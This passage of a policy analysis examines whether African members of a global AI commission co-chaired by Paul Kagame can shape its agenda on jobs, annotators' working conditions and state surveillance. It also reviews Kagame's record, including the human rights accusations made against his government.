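Training without jobs could make that frustration worse. Many of the Commission's members offer training, but fewer have offered to buy from African companies. Orange could buy a customer-service assistant in Wolof, Senegal's most widely spoken language, from a start-up in Dakar. Roche could pay a Kenyan company to adapt a diagnostic tool for clinics with poor connections. Contracts like these would help young developers more than another course would, though Orange might have to choose the start-up over a larger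 supplier such as Salesforce. The contracts wouldn't create millions of jobs, because that would take growth across the whole economy.

Munga's fifth issue is the harm AI can do. Her examples include lost jobs, AI models that leave out African languages, cyber incidents involving AI agents, and the exploitation of data annotators, who label images or rate chatbot answers to help train models. Many annotators work for contractors, often for low pay, and some spend their days looking at violent or abusive material.

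The Commission could make quick progress on annotators' working conditions, because the AI developers on it are customers of the contractors that employ annotators. Anthropic, Cohere and Google could jointly set minimum pay, limit exposure to disturbing material and let outside inspectors check compliance. African governments can also regulate the contractors, but if one country does so alone, the work may move to a neighbouring country. A rule that applies to a customer's contractors in every country would work better.

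Munga also lists state surveillance of government critics. The Commission is badly placed to address this because governments carry out the surveillance and some governments are members, while the critics have no seat.

### Do the seats bring influence?

*Kagame co-chairs global AI commission*, an article in the trade publication ITWeb Africa, opens by saying that Africa "has taken a leadership role" in AI governance. That depends on what the African members can change, and so far there is no public example of a change they have made. Kagame helped to found the Commission and may have shaped its three focus areas, but the other African members apparently joined after those were set.

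Every member state has a seat at the ITU, but poorer countries often couldn't afford to prepare proposals or send engineers to the meetings where technical standards were written. For more than two decades, the agency has run a programme to close this "standardization gap" between developing and developed countries. The Commission may repeat the pattern, because Microsoft can have lawyers and engineers study every draft, while a ministry in Windhoek may have a few officials who follow AI alongside their other work.

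Kagame's years as co-chair of the Broadband Commission are harder to interpret. Africa still has the lowest internet use of any region, but he may have had a good deal of influence within a commission that had little influence over the price of phones. If so, African members could get the wording they want into a call to action and still see few results at home.

African members would probably get further with one joint request than with five separate ones. Munga sees an opening for them to "coordinate around shared continental priorities" when the Commission sets its agenda. For instance, they could build on Teo's request for advice on buying AI by asking for a published list of what each African government pays for cloud computing. The companies would find it awkward to refuse five policymakers at once, especially when one of them chairs the Commission. Governments without seats can't try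 this, so Latin American and Pacific countries would have to find a sympathetic member to raise their concerns.

### Kagame as co-chair

Kagame has argued for African AI for longer than most heads of state. At the Kigali summit, which his government hosted for more than 1,000 people, he said that Africa must be "an active player" as well as a market (Ochieng, 2025, *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*). In the same speech, available on PaulKagame.rw, he regretted that a few countries dominate AI and said that Africa must not end up playing catch-up again. At the time, UNDP, whose head is now a Commissioner, was helping Rwanda set up an AI authority.

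Kagame also chaired the African Union from 2018 to 2019 and is its champion for domestic health financing, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *H.E. President Paul Kagame*. In that role he urges African governments to spend more of their own money on health. This experience could be useful if the Commission works on AI in clinics, because a donated diagnostic system still needs repairs and staff, which the health budget has to pay for after the donor leaves.

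Some of his priorities may suit Rwanda better than its poorer neighbours. At the Commission's launch, he said, "Today, connectivity is no longer the end goal," and then described a shift to growth based on data, according to PaulKagame.rw. He probably meant that a connection is only useful for what people do with it. But in countries where most people are still offline, a minister could reasonably put connectivity first.

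Not every African government regards him as its spokesman. The Democratic Republic of Congo accuses Rwanda of supporting the M23 rebels in its eastern provinces. UN experts have reported evidence of that support, but Rwanda denies providing it.

The human rights record of Kagame's government got little attention when the Commission began. Neither ITWeb Africa nor the Rwandan outlet KT Press mentioned it. Munga welcomes the African co-chair and doesn't discuss his politics. The civil society groups that wrote to the ITU in July complained about missing seats but not about Kagame. His official biography lists "peace and reconciliation" and "women's empowerment" among the hallmarks of his presidency.

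Human rights organisations, however, have for years accused Kagame's government of jailing opponents and journalists and of spying on critics abroad, including with phone spyware, which the government denies. These accusations matter for his new job because Munga wants the Commission to take up state surveillance as part of its work on AI Trust. Kagame could answer some of the doubts by putting the subject on the agenda and inviting people who have been spied on to give evidence. If he leaves it off, no other Commissioner is in a good position to insist, since the ministers have to work with him and several of the companies want to do business in Rwanda.
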